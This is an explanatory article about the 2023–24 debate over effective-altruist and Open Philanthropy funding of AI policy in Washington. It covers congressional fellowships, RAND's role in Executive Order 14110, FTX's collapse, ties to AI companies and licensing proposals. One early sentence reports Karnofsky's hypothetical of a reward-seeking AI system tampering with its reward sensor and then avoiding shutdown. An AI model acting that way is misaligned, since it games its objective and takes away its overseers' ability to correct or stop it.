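# The 2023–24 debate over effective altruist funding and Washington AI policy

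## Effective altruism, its funders and the Politico stories

In October 2023 the news site Politico began a series of stories about who was paying for AI expertise in Washington. The reporter, Brendan Bordelon, traced much of the money to Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that mainly spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Both have long been close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Critics said that a billionaire-funded network was pushing Washington to focus AI policy on a speculative danger, or to adopt rules that would suit the leading AI companies. Open Philanthropy, its grantees and their allies rejected both charges, and defenders pointed out that the technology industry's lobbying effort was larger.

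### From malaria nets to AI

Effective altruism (EA) developed in the late 2000s among philosophers and charity analysts who wanted to know where a donation or a career would do the most good. Its followers compare causes by results per dollar and give little weight to personal ties, such as loyalty to a local food bank. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (October 2022) gives as the classic example the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys mosquito nets for sub-Saharan Africa. GiveWell, a charity evaluator at the centre of the movement, calculated that the more than $187 million it directed to nets and malaria medicine in 2021 saved over 36,000 lives, or roughly one per $5,000.

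The same arithmetic led part of the movement to shift its focus from malaria to the far future. Longtermists give people not yet born the same weight as people alive now. If ten trillion people could live in the centuries ahead, a grant that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million saves ten million lives in expectation, far more than any bed-net programme could. The weak point is the one-in-a-million figure, because nobody can check it against results the way GiveWell can check malaria deaths.

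Open Philanthropy's early case for working on AI relied more on how soon advanced AI might arrive than on concern for future generations. Holden Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explained in 2016 why the funder would make the subject a priority. Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who helped to lead Open Philanthropy, saw at least a 10% chance that "transformative" AI would arrive within twenty years, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He expected the results to be good on the whole, but he thought catastrophe could come about in two ways. Authoritarians or terrorists might misuse the technology, or a capable system might pursue the goal its programmers had specified instead of the one they intended. He gave the example of a system that learns by collecting a reward signal and, if it became capable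 enough, could tamper with the sensor that reports the reward and then avoid shutdown.

Karnofsky also listed job losses and inequality as risks, but he thought Open Philanthropy was less likely to work on them because they would probably develop gradually, do less extreme damage and attract more attention from others. He wanted institutions with policy expertise to study how governments should respond to advanced AI, and the later Washington grants partly met this aim. He also worried that publicity about catastrophe might lead to "premature and/or counterproductive regulation". Seven years later, some critics accused Open Philanthropy of encouraging something similar.

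Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, and became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). For most of its history it worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", according to *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, when it was advising a growing number of other donors. The press release from Coefficient Giving (2025) put its total giving since 2014 at more than $4 billion.

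AI accounted for a minority of that budget. *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* (Berger, 2023) reported that the organisation recommended over $650 million in grants across all causes in 2022. Up to then, about 70% of its money had gone to global health and wellbeing and about 30% to longtermist causes, which include pandemics as well as AI. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) put its spending on addressing harms from future AI at more than $330 million by October 2023. Its AI grants also paid for technical research on making AI systems safe, so the figure does not show how much it spent on influencing Congress.

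By 2023 many of the people in Washington who worried about AI belonged to one of two camps. The first focused on catastrophic risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death or, in the "existential" case, human extinction. The second focused on present-day harms attributed to AI systems already in use, such as bias, loss of privacy, disinformation and copyright infringement. The camps disagreed about evidence as well as priorities. A biased lending model has victims and leaves records, whereas Karnofsky had conceded in 2016 that the risks he was concerned with did not apply to the AI systems of the day. Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, told MIT Technology Review that it was "very strange" to conclude that doing the most good meant working on artificial general intelligence while people were starving. One reply, based on Karnofsky's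 reasoning, is that research fields and institutions grow slowly, so someone has to fund them before the danger arrives.

Congress could in principle legislate on both long-term and immediate dangers, but it passes few technology laws, and the two camps wanted different ones. A proposed licensing rule would require companies to get government permission to develop the most advanced AI, but it would not help someone denied a loan because of a biased model. Bordelon's first story described the attention to long-term dangers as "a focus critics fear will divert Congress from more immediate rules". Lazzaro (2023) repeated the line in Fortune four days later, in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*.

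### The coverage, October 2023 to May 2024

Politico had already reported in December 2022 that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was helping to fund dozens of jobs in the Biden administration. In September 2023 its European edition described how people worried about an AI catastrophe were shaping the plans of Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister. Bordelon's stories from Washington followed.

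- 13 October 2023: Open Philanthropy was paying, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, for AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.
- 3 December 2023: Technology companies, Google and Microsoft among them, were also funding congressional staff who worked on AI.
- 16 December 2023: The RAND Corporation, a think tank with Open Philanthropy money, had helped to draft Executive Order 14110, President Biden's AI order of 30 October.
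- 26 December 2023: Members of Congress had challenged a federal science agency over an AI research grant to RAND.
- 30 December 2023: Newcomers preoccupied with AI catastrophe had set off a culture clash with the capital's established technology-policy experts.
- 23 February 2024: Nonprofits with money from the same circle of donors were stepping up their lobbying.
- May 2024: Lobbyists for the AI industry had gained the upper hand.

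The second and last of these stories make it hard to argue that Bordelon covered only one movement, but his framing is easier to question. Politico's headline on 26 December described a letter that lawmakers had sent on 14 December as a warning from Congress to a science agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) presented the letter more mildly, as a bipartisan request for details of how the agency's new AI Safety Institute would fund and oversee research.

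From October to February none of the headlines used the words "effective altruism". Politico's editors wrote of a "billionaire-backed network", of "tech billionaires" and of a "tech-linked think tank". These were fair descriptions of Moskovitz's wealth, but a reader could easily take them to mean the technology industry, and some did. Lazzaro treated the fellowships as the work of "Silicon Valley forces" and went straight on to the lobbying budgets of Amazon, Apple and Meta. By September 2024 Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, was calling Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI, in a letter to RAND (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). This was wrong, because Open Philanthropy had ties to both companies but got its money mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna.

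On 20 October 2023, a week after the first Politico story, Matsakis reported in Semafor on several new AI think tanks, most of them linked to EA. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which works on the risks of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time), got its funding from Rethink Priorities, an EA-linked organisation that had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy to study AI governance. Eric Gastfriend, a health-care entrepreneur, said he was the sole funder of Americans for Responsible Innovation. Daniel Colson's AI Policy Institute had started with money from anonymous donors in technology and finance and had already met two dozen lawmakers. The Center for AI Safety, an Open Philanthropy grantee, had just registered its first federal lobbyist.

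The movement's reach extended beyond Open Philanthropy's funding. Gastfriend had co-founded an EA student group at Harvard, and Colson had once helped to run a project to start such groups at every college. Matsakis judged that the new groups belonged to one "broad ideological tradition" even where they differed on specifics. That claim about shared beliefs and old friendships needs different evidence from a claim about who pays whose salary, but much of the coverage conflated the two.

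### Sam Bankman-Fried and the collapse of FTX

The first stories appeared while Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's other major funder, was on trial in New York. Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was the best-known example of "earning to give", the practice of getting rich in order to donate. He said he had built FTX to give away 99% of what it earned him, and he planned to donate up to $1 billion by the end of 2022. MIT Technology Review reported that his FTX Future Fund, which he set up that year, had made 262 grants and investments by June. AI was among the fund's main subjects.

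He also spent money on politics. A political action committee he established spent $11 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a former researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, in a 2022 Democratic primary for a House seat in Oregon. Flynn campaigned on economic growth and on preparing for pandemics and other disasters. Few locals had heard of him, the television advertisements made people suspicious, and one constituent called him "Mr. Creepy Funds". He lost to Andrea Salinas. Distrust of EA money in politics therefore predates both the Politico series and public knowledge of the fraud.

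FTX failed in November 2022, when customers tried to withdraw deposits that the company could not repay. Police arrested Bankman-Fried the following month. His trial opened ten days before Bordelon's story on the fellows, and the jury convicted him on 2 November 2023, a month before the story on company-funded staff. The judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison. *Convicted crypto fraudster seeking Trump pardon loses bid* (McGreevy, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the conviction and the sentence in June 2026. *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Bankman-Fried had applied for a presidential pardon that week.

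FTX's collapse took away a large source of money for AI work while the other large source, Open Philanthropy, was shrinking. Open Philanthropy had nothing invested in FTX, but Berger wrote that its available assets lost almost half their value during 2022, mostly because share prices fell. In November it paused most new longtermist grants while it decided how much stricter to be in choosing them.

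Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, reported that staff had ranked nearly all of Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants from the previous 18 months, along with some from FTX-linked funders. They sorted the grants into tiers and worked out how far down the list a sustainable budget would reach. About 40% of Open Philanthropy's own past spending would have cleared the resulting bar outright, and another 30% under certain conditions. Karnofsky still expected the funder's longtermist giving to hold steady or rise, because so many good projects now lacked another backer. Open Philanthropy also opened a programme for Future Fund grantees hurt by FTX's collapse.

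This made Open Philanthropy's judgement matter more to anyone seeking money to work on AI risk. Smaller donors remained, such as the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, and Colson and Gastfriend show that a group could start without a grant from Moskovitz's foundation. But an organisation that could have approached two very large funders in mid-2022 now had only one. That may partly explain why so many of the connections Bordelon traced a year later led to Open Philanthropy.

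FTX's collapse damaged the movement's reputation more widely than its budget. A week after FTX filed for bankruptcy, Cheney (2022), in *What will FTX's collapse mean for global health and development?*, described a blow to the whole EA community, including the part that pays for malaria nets. Reporters on AI policy could then use the scandal to introduce the movement to readers who had never heard of it. Bordelon's series cited a New Yorker essay on Bankman-Fried, effective altruism and "the question of complicity". Matsakis mentioned Bankman-Fried's arrest in the same sentence in which she reported that Colson had recently tried to distance himself from EA, but she did not quote Colson on his reasons. If people in his position were dropping the label to avoid the association, they also made it harder for outsiders to see who shared a background.

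Effective altruism's association with Bankman-Fried has lasted. In September 2026, Trump administration officials attacked the movement by name for its part in calls to slow AI development. In *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, Scribner (2026) reminded Axios readers of Bankman-Fried's conviction.

The fraud is weak evidence about the AI policy grants. The jury found that Bankman-Fried had cheated FTX's customers, investors and lenders, and it heard no case about fellowships or think tanks. Prosecutors did say that customers' money had gone into his political donations, which taints his own campaign spending. Moskovitz made his money at Facebook and at Asana, a software company. Whether a foundation should pay the salary of someone who advises a senator on AI does not depend on whether FTX was an honest business.

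The affair weakens the defence that care with evidence makes the movement's leaders unusually safe judges of where money should go. They had embraced a donor whose fortune rested on fraud. It also strengthened a complaint that Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, had made to MIT Technology Review weeks before FTX failed. "There's a small number of key funders who have a very particular ideology," he said, and he thought they selected, knowingly or not, for ideas they already liked. FTX's collapse in November 2022 left even fewer funders, so a researcher who disagreed with Open Philanthropy about which AI risks mattered had fewer places to take a proposal.

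## Grants to fellows and think tanks, and how the recipients answered

Bordelon opened his series with the fellowships. Open Philanthropy spent much less on them than on grants to think tanks, but they drew sharper objections because congressional fellows work inside the offices that write the law.

### From a grant to a Senate office

Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first group of fellows. The people who ran the programme began as consultants to Open Philanthropy, then launched the Horizon Institute for Public Service as a separate nonprofit that could pay the fellows itself. Horizon selects technology specialists and covers their salaries while they work for a congressional office, a federal agency or a think tank. Politico gave the legal basis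 for the government placements as the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets outside nonprofits pay people who work in government.

By October 2023 Horizon fellows worked for several senators central to AI legislation. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for his AI plans, and each of the three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed a licensing regime with Josh Hawley. Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and with the House Science and Senate Commerce committees. Photographs taken inside a closed Senate forum on AI that September showed the fellows from Rounds's and Heinrich's offices.

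Tim Stretton, who directs work on congressional oversight at the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests, and should not draft bills or brief lawmakers where a backer might gain. Open Philanthropy's website listed "drafting legislation" among the fellows' tasks. Stretton also described the fellows as the AI industry's staffers, which misstated where Open Philanthropy's money came from. His rule does not depend on that description, because a foundation with firm views on AI law has a policy interest even if it does not profit from the result.

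David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, was more worried about disclosure. He thought paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide the link to Open Philanthropy. He compared this to AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby group, using a supposedly independent foundation to fund foreign-policy experts for congressional offices.

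Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and director, answered that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said the funder had taken no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, even while Horizon's founders were still consulting for Open Philanthropy.

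A document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022 is in tension with these answers. It described the programme as open to applicants who shared the funder's "interests in global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts", but it also welcomed "ideological diversity" and did not require any particular worldview. This was not a test of belief, and nobody has identified a sceptic whom Horizon turned away. Still, the wording signalled to likely applicants whom the funder had in mind, and people who shared its concerns had more reason to apply. Horizon's later page about the fellowship omitted that language.

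Some later evidence favours Horizon. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, published in late 2025, counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. It also reported that some fellows had written essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against burdensome regulation. Horizon told the newspaper that it does not "take or advance particular policy positions" and that the host organisation decides what a fellow works on.

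Horizon and its funder were less open about money. In October 2023 Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on the fellows since the first grant, because the figure was "in flux", and Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's budget came from Open Philanthropy. The Washington Examiner later reported that Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, about four times the original grant. Horizon says it has many donors across the political spectrum, but it took so much from one couple's foundation that it has to explain what it means by operating independently. Skaggs had asked for full disclosure, and he was right that the public did not have it.

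The congressional offices mostly stressed that the senators were in charge. A spokesperson for Heinrich said the senator decided policy and that the fellow always worked under senior aides. Young's office said its fellow had "limited involvement in AI policymaking". Blumenthal's spokesperson said the senator made his own decisions, but would not say whether the fellow was helping with the licensing plan. Rounds's office did not reply. Supervision limits a fellow's freedom, but a fellow who knows more about AI than their colleagues still has influence. However, Politico did not identify a provision that a fellow had written to benefit a funder.

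### Other fellowships on Capitol Hill

Zwetsloot and Levine both pointed out that other groups pay for technologists in Congress. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has done so for about fifty years and placed more than 270 scientists and engineers across Congress and the agencies in 2023. TechCongress, a smaller programme founded by a former congressional aide, has put 123 fellows into congressional offices and committees over ten years, by its own count in *Meet the Fellows*. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, staff budgets are tight, and outside money has filled part of the gap. Zwetsloot said that ideally the government would have its own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower it.

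Two months after his first story, Bordelon showed that technology companies were also paying for fellows. His *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (2023) described six AI fellows whom AAAS had placed that October with Heinrich, Rounds, three other senators and the Senate Banking Committee. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the money. The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI. He pitched it to the head of AAAS at a dinner in July, then wrote to friends who ran the companies asking for support. Horizon added $150,000 from what Zwetsloot called "leftover general funds". AAAS said the companies had no say in choosing fellows or offices, much as Open Philanthropy had said about Horizon.

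Stretton made the same complaint about the AAAS fellows as he had about Horizon's. He asked readers to imagine large banks paying for staff on the committee that oversees banking. By his reasoning, the corporate programme is a clearer example of the problem, since Google and Microsoft sell the products that Congress was considering regulating. Horizon looks better by comparison, but the practice could still be bad even if it is common.

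TechCongress is a better test of whether fellowships need to work this way. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, provided its first funding, but by 2023 it had stopped taking corporate money and relied on foundations such as Knight and Ford. Its founder, Travis Moore, told Bordelon that he considers it a "red flag" when an applicant wants to work only on AI. Such a programme still gives lawmakers expertise, and is less likely to send them people who share a donor's particular concern. It does little to reduce turnover. Moore said two-thirds of TechCongress fellows wanted to stay in Congress, but fewer than a third could.

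### The think-tank grants

Open Philanthropy gave far larger sums to research organisations. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University received $55 million ahead of its 2019 launch and another $42 million in 2021, which made up almost all of its funding. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which works on defence policy, received several smaller grants, including one in 2020 that supported Paul Scharre, a researcher there who later advocated licensing for advanced AI.

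Each centre defended its independence. CSET's spokesperson, Tessa Baker, told Politico that it kept "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations, and that some of its researchers worked on AI's present-day harms. CNAS said it took no institutional positions on policy. In a November report, CNAS (2025) also stated that it names all its donors on its website every year. Readers can check that list, but they have to take CSET's assurance largely on trust. CSET would also have lost more than CNAS if its main donor had left.

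CSET staff also moved into government. Jason Matheny, its founding director, worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022. For *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), the Washington Examiner used a public-records request to obtain papers showing that he hired Ben Buchanan from CSET under the 1970 Act to help with AI policy. Buchanan later helped design the restrictions on advanced chip exports to China. Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, but the federal government reimbursed the university each month, so taxpayers funded his position, unlike that of a Horizon fellow.

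Buchanan told the newspaper that he had obeyed the law and the ethics rules, and that he "answered only to President Biden" and his senior staff. He added that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Washington Examiner cautioned that a shared employer does not mean that donors dictated anyone's views, since donors often back people who already agree with them. That explanation seems more likely here, but donors still have a good deal of power over which experts have institutional support when a new administration is hiring.

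Matheny became chief executive of RAND after leaving the White House, and Open Philanthropy began funding RAND's work on AI in 2023. The two totals cited since then for that year, "$15 million" and "$16 million", cover different gifts. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2023) records $5.5 million in April. Politico reported another $10 million in May for biosecurity, and its "more than $15 million" is the sum of those two gifts. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records another $10.5 million in October. Senator Cruz's $16 million combines the April and October gifts and leaves out the biosecurity gift.

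The three gifts total $26 million. Open Philanthropy later listed the biosecurity gift at $14 million, so the total may have reached $30 million if the extra money arrived in the same year. The October gift also supported RAND's graduate school and a new centre for the study of China, so not all of the money paid for work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy continued to fund RAND after the criticism, making several more gifts in 2024 and 2025, including $2.5 million that Good Ventures recorded in May 2025.

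Open Philanthropy let Matheny decide how to spend its gifts to RAND. This supports RAND's claim that the funder did not buy particular findings, because it had not requested any. It also means that Open Philanthropy made the decisive judgement earlier, when it chose to fund a leader whose past work it admired.

Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, testified to the Senate in September 2023. A footnote to his testimony contains RAND's statement on conflicts of interest, in which RAND says that it screens projects, requires staff to disclose conflicts and names the source of funding for its published research. The footnote adds that testimony "is not a research publication". Alstott's text does not mention Open Philanthropy, so the senators would not have learned from it that Open Philanthropy, which had a strong interest in the subject, had given RAND more than $15 million.

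### RAND and Executive Order 14110

Biden's AI order let critics compare a grantee's proposals with an actual government rule. RAND received the first gift in April 2023. On 19 April, Alstott, who had worked with Matheny in the White House, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several members of the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic group that eBay founder Pierre Omidyar set up. The proposal aimed to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI systems. Alstott wrote that he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, that it was "not a RAND report", and that recipients should keep it off the public internet.

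RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, told Politico that Alstott had wanted the document kept private because it was not final, and that Open Philanthropy's money did not affect RAND's recommendations. The timing is weak evidence against his claim about the money, because a proposal that 40 staffers had seen by 19 April was probably under way before the gift arrived. The request for secrecy is harder to defend, because the public could not examine the plan lawmakers were receiving for regulating an industry.

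Alstott made his case openly on 19 September, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee alongside CSET's executive director, Dewey Murdick, and Gregory Allen of the Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies. At least two of the three witnesses came from organisations funded by Open Philanthropy. *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023) made six recommendations, covering large computing clusters, the security and testing of frontier models, and companies that make DNA to order.

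The Washington Examiner reported that, shortly before Biden signed the order on 30 October, Matheny told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action" due from the White House the following week. Politico reported in December that RAND staff had helped write the order's reporting requirements. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) relayed Hiday's reply that RAND exists to do research and share its expertise with policymakers. RAND later told Fox News that Matheny himself had "no role" in crafting the order.

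Think tanks often help governments with technical drafting, so the dispute is about who first proposed the rules. An AI researcher interviewed by Politico and quoted by Liberty Nation argued that RAND had been "the initial recommender for key provisions" when it should have been helping the administration carry out its own priorities. In the researcher's view, this made RAND an "influence operation". But the White House could have refused, and an administration can adopt an outside idea because it thinks the idea is good.

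RAND also figured in the dispute over the letter that six members of the House Science Committee sent to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on 14 December. Their staff had learned on 2 November that NIST planned to fund AI safety research at two outside groups without an open competition. The letter named neither group, but *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* (2023) reported that two anonymous sources had told Politico one was RAND. One source worked on policy for a major technology company, which may have had its own reasons to want RAND kept out.

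The lawmakers were also concerned about research quality, and cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example of work that had not gone through academic peer review. NIST replied that it was exploring a competitive process and had made no decisions. RAND did not answer Politico's questions about a partnership.

In his September 2024 letter to RAND, Cruz demanded that it explain its part in the order and list everyone there who had worked on it. He spent most of the letter treating the order as a continuation of what he called the administration's censorship of social media. To show RAND's influence, he claimed that the order "captures all six" of Alstott's recommendations, but the text in the Federal Register (2023) does not support that claim.

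| Alstott's recommendation | What the order did |
|---|---|
| Make owners report large computing clusters, secure them, and check the identity of anyone running a very large computation | Required reports on clusters, set no security standard for them, and planned identity checks for foreign customers only |
| Make developers secure models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Required developers above the same threshold to report their security measures, without setting a minimum |
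| Have independent assessors review frontier models before, during and after training, with the option of holding back unsafe ones | Required developers to report the results of safety tests, with no independent review and no power to hold a model back |
| Create a safe harbour in which companies and government can share safety problems | Included no such scheme among its safety and security measures |
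| Make gene-synthesis companies check their customers | Encouraged checks, and told agencies to make federally funded researchers buy from companies that follow the government's framework |
| Make companies screen synthetic DNA above a set length for dangerous sequences | Encouraged screening through the same framework, with no set length |

The order covered most of Alstott's subjects, but it replaced most of his mandates with reports or incentives. The most telling overlap is the shared threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which fits the account that RAND helped write the reporting rules. The order was looser on computing clusters than Alstott had suggested. He gave 10,000 advanced chips as an example of a cluster worth reporting, but the order set the threshold at 10²⁰ operations a second, which 10,000 of the best chips of 2023 could not reach.

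The largest gap concerns licensing. Alstott's third recommendation came closest to the proposal he had circulated in April, because it would have let the government delay a model it considered unsafe. This was RAND's most far-reaching idea, and the order contained nothing like it, possibly because Biden lacked the authority to go that far without Congress.

Cruz was also wrong to write that Matheny "is" one of the trustees who help choose Anthropic's board. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the September 2023 Anthropic announcement that Cruz cited, named Matheny among the first five trustees. But he left in December 2023, nine months before Cruz wrote, to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work, according to an Anthropic notice quoted in the comments on Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024). Matheny was still a trustee when Biden signed the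 order.

The order lasted less than fifteen months. Two RAND researchers, Todd Helmus and Bilva Chandra, had warned in April 2024 that a new president could overturn it, and Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), his own 2026 order on advanced AI includes some similar tasks. It asks developers to give the government access to their most capable models 30 days before public release. Defense One (2026) reported that it also forbids federal agencies to impose licensing on AI products.

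## Did the funding serve AI companies or crowd out present-day harms?

Whether the grants helped the leading AI companies is a separate question from whether they drew Congress away from present-day harms, though the coverage often conflated the two. A foundation with no stake in any AI company could still take up senators' time with talk of human extinction, and a rule that shielded OpenAI from competitors could also restrict biased software.

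### Ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

Moskovitz and Open Philanthropy already had financial ties to OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In 2016 Altman led a $50 million venture-capital investment in Moskovitz's company Asana, according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million the following year, and Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, according to Fortune (2025). Levine said the grant was "to support work on AI safety, not an equity investment", so Open Philanthropy would not profit from it as OpenAI grew.

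The ties to Anthropic were closer. Former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, and Moskovitz was among the investors who put $124 million into it that year. By October 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance and policy, was one of Anthropic's four directors. Karnofsky was married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once roomed with her brother Dario, its chief executive. Matheny of RAND was one of Anthropic's trustees.

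Levine told Bordelon that it was "misguided" to think money motivated the funder or its grantees, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. His answer dealt with motives, but a conflict of interest can exist without a bad motive. Muehlhauser helped direct grants to groups that proposed rules for AI companies while owing duties to one of those companies as a director. Karnofsky has acknowledged a financial interest in OpenAI and Anthropic through his wife. People with such ties may act honestly, but lawmakers hearing from their grantees had good reason to want to know about the ties.

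Profit is still a poor explanation for the grants. Open Philanthropy made AI a priority in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. Even if Moskovitz had supplied the whole $124 million, it would have been less than 1% of his fortune, which Politico put at nearly $19 billion in 2023. He told Politico that he had invested to address safety and security, and pledged that any returns would be "entirely redirected back into our philanthropic work".

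The stake later became far more valuable and was worth billions of dollars by November 2026. Moskovitz and Tuna had moved their shares to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling them, according to a New York Times story that Jacobine (2026) reposted at length in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. Levine, speaking for the couple, would not name the nonprofit.

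If Levine's account is right, rules that favoured Anthropic would no longer make Moskovitz richer. But they would give an unnamed charity more to spend, and outsiders cannot tell whether that charity funds work on AI policy. The transfer came more than a year after the first Politico stories, so in 2023 the public had only Moskovitz's promise.

### Whom would licensing have protected?

The ties would have mattered most if Open Philanthropy's grantees were promoting rules that protected its friends' companies. Critics thought licensing was such a rule. Blumenthal and Hawley published a licensing framework in early September 2023, and several people at organisations funded by Open Philanthropy supported the general idea. Matheny recommended licensing to the House Science Committee and in the Washington Post. A CSET analysis quoted testimony by CSET's director that the country might need a new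 agency "to license AI software".

Under the senators' framework, an independent body would have issued the licences. Developers would have needed one for "sophisticated general purpose AI models (e.g. GPT-4)" and for models with high-risk uses such as facial recognition, according to the wording quoted in DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models* (2023). Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023) noted that private parties would also be able to sue. Blumenthal hoped for a detailed proposal by the end of the year, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. Congress did not enact the framework, which AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) lists only as a proposal.

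Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thought only a few companies would be able to comply with licensing. She told Bordelon that it "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further". Levine wrote that rules for frontier models would instead impose costs "specifically for companies that already have vast resources", and that start-ups building less dangerous systems would gain an advantage because the rules would not apply to them.

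Levine had in mind a start-up with a small model, which would never need a licence, while Raji's argument applies to a company that wants to challenge OpenAI and must first get the government's permission. Both could be right about the same law, since it could exempt small developers while making it harder for any of them to grow into a rival to OpenAI.

Levine's argument works only if the threshold stays above what small companies can build, and the framework did little to ensure that it would. It used GPT-4 as its example of a sophisticated model, and smaller companies could expect to reach that level as computing became cheaper. The published provision on high-risk uses had no exemption for small companies, so one selling facial recognition might have needed a licence even though its product could not cause a catastrophe. That provision dealt with a present-day harm, the kind Raji wanted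 Congress to address, and may have burdened small firms more than the provision on models like GPT-4.

Raji's argument works only if a licence is expensive compared with the other costs of competing. That is doubtful for a well-funded challenger. Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI by October 2023, and Amazon was planning to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. A company that can raise that much could afford lawyers and safety tests. Her case is stronger for open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use and often earn nothing from them. A regulator might also refuse them a licence outright, because nobody can recall a model after its release.

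The companies disagreed. Altman called for licensing at a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, where he appeared with Christina Montgomery of IBM and the psychologist Gary Marcus (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). Gorrell reported in *Sam Altman Suggests AI Licensing Regime In Senate AI Hearing* that Altman wanted the requirement to depend on a model's capacity, ideally covering companies like Google and OpenAI but exempting smaller, open-source ones. This was close to the arrangement Levine later defended. Critics saw the proposal as a way for OpenAI to protect its lead.

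Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed licensing in a tweet that June, saying it "looks like picking winners". This was much the same objection as Raji's, though Clark's own company was one of the likely winners. His tweet counts against the self-interest charge, because if Open Philanthropy's network were working for the companies it had ties to, its grantees would hardly have promoted a rule that a founder of the closest one opposed. But a single tweet does not show what Anthropic wanted in private, and the company's spokespeople would not comment on the record about Open Philanthropy's goals in Washington.

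Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and a former effective altruist, offered a better explanation in Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*. He said many in the movement "do think that fewer players who are more carefully watched is safer". People who believe this may accept a concentrated industry for the sake of safety, without expecting to make money from it. Regulatory capture could still follow, since a rule can benefit OpenAI whatever its supporters intended. That is a good reason to look closely at how a licensing law is designed, but it does not show that anyone paid to get one.

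Altman's support for licensing did not last. When he returned to the Senate in May 2025, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", which Fortune (2025) contrasted with his earlier call for a licensing agency. If OpenAI had been counting on licences to keep competitors out, he would have had a reason to keep asking for them, though he may have judged that the new administration would never agree.

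### Competition for Congress's attention

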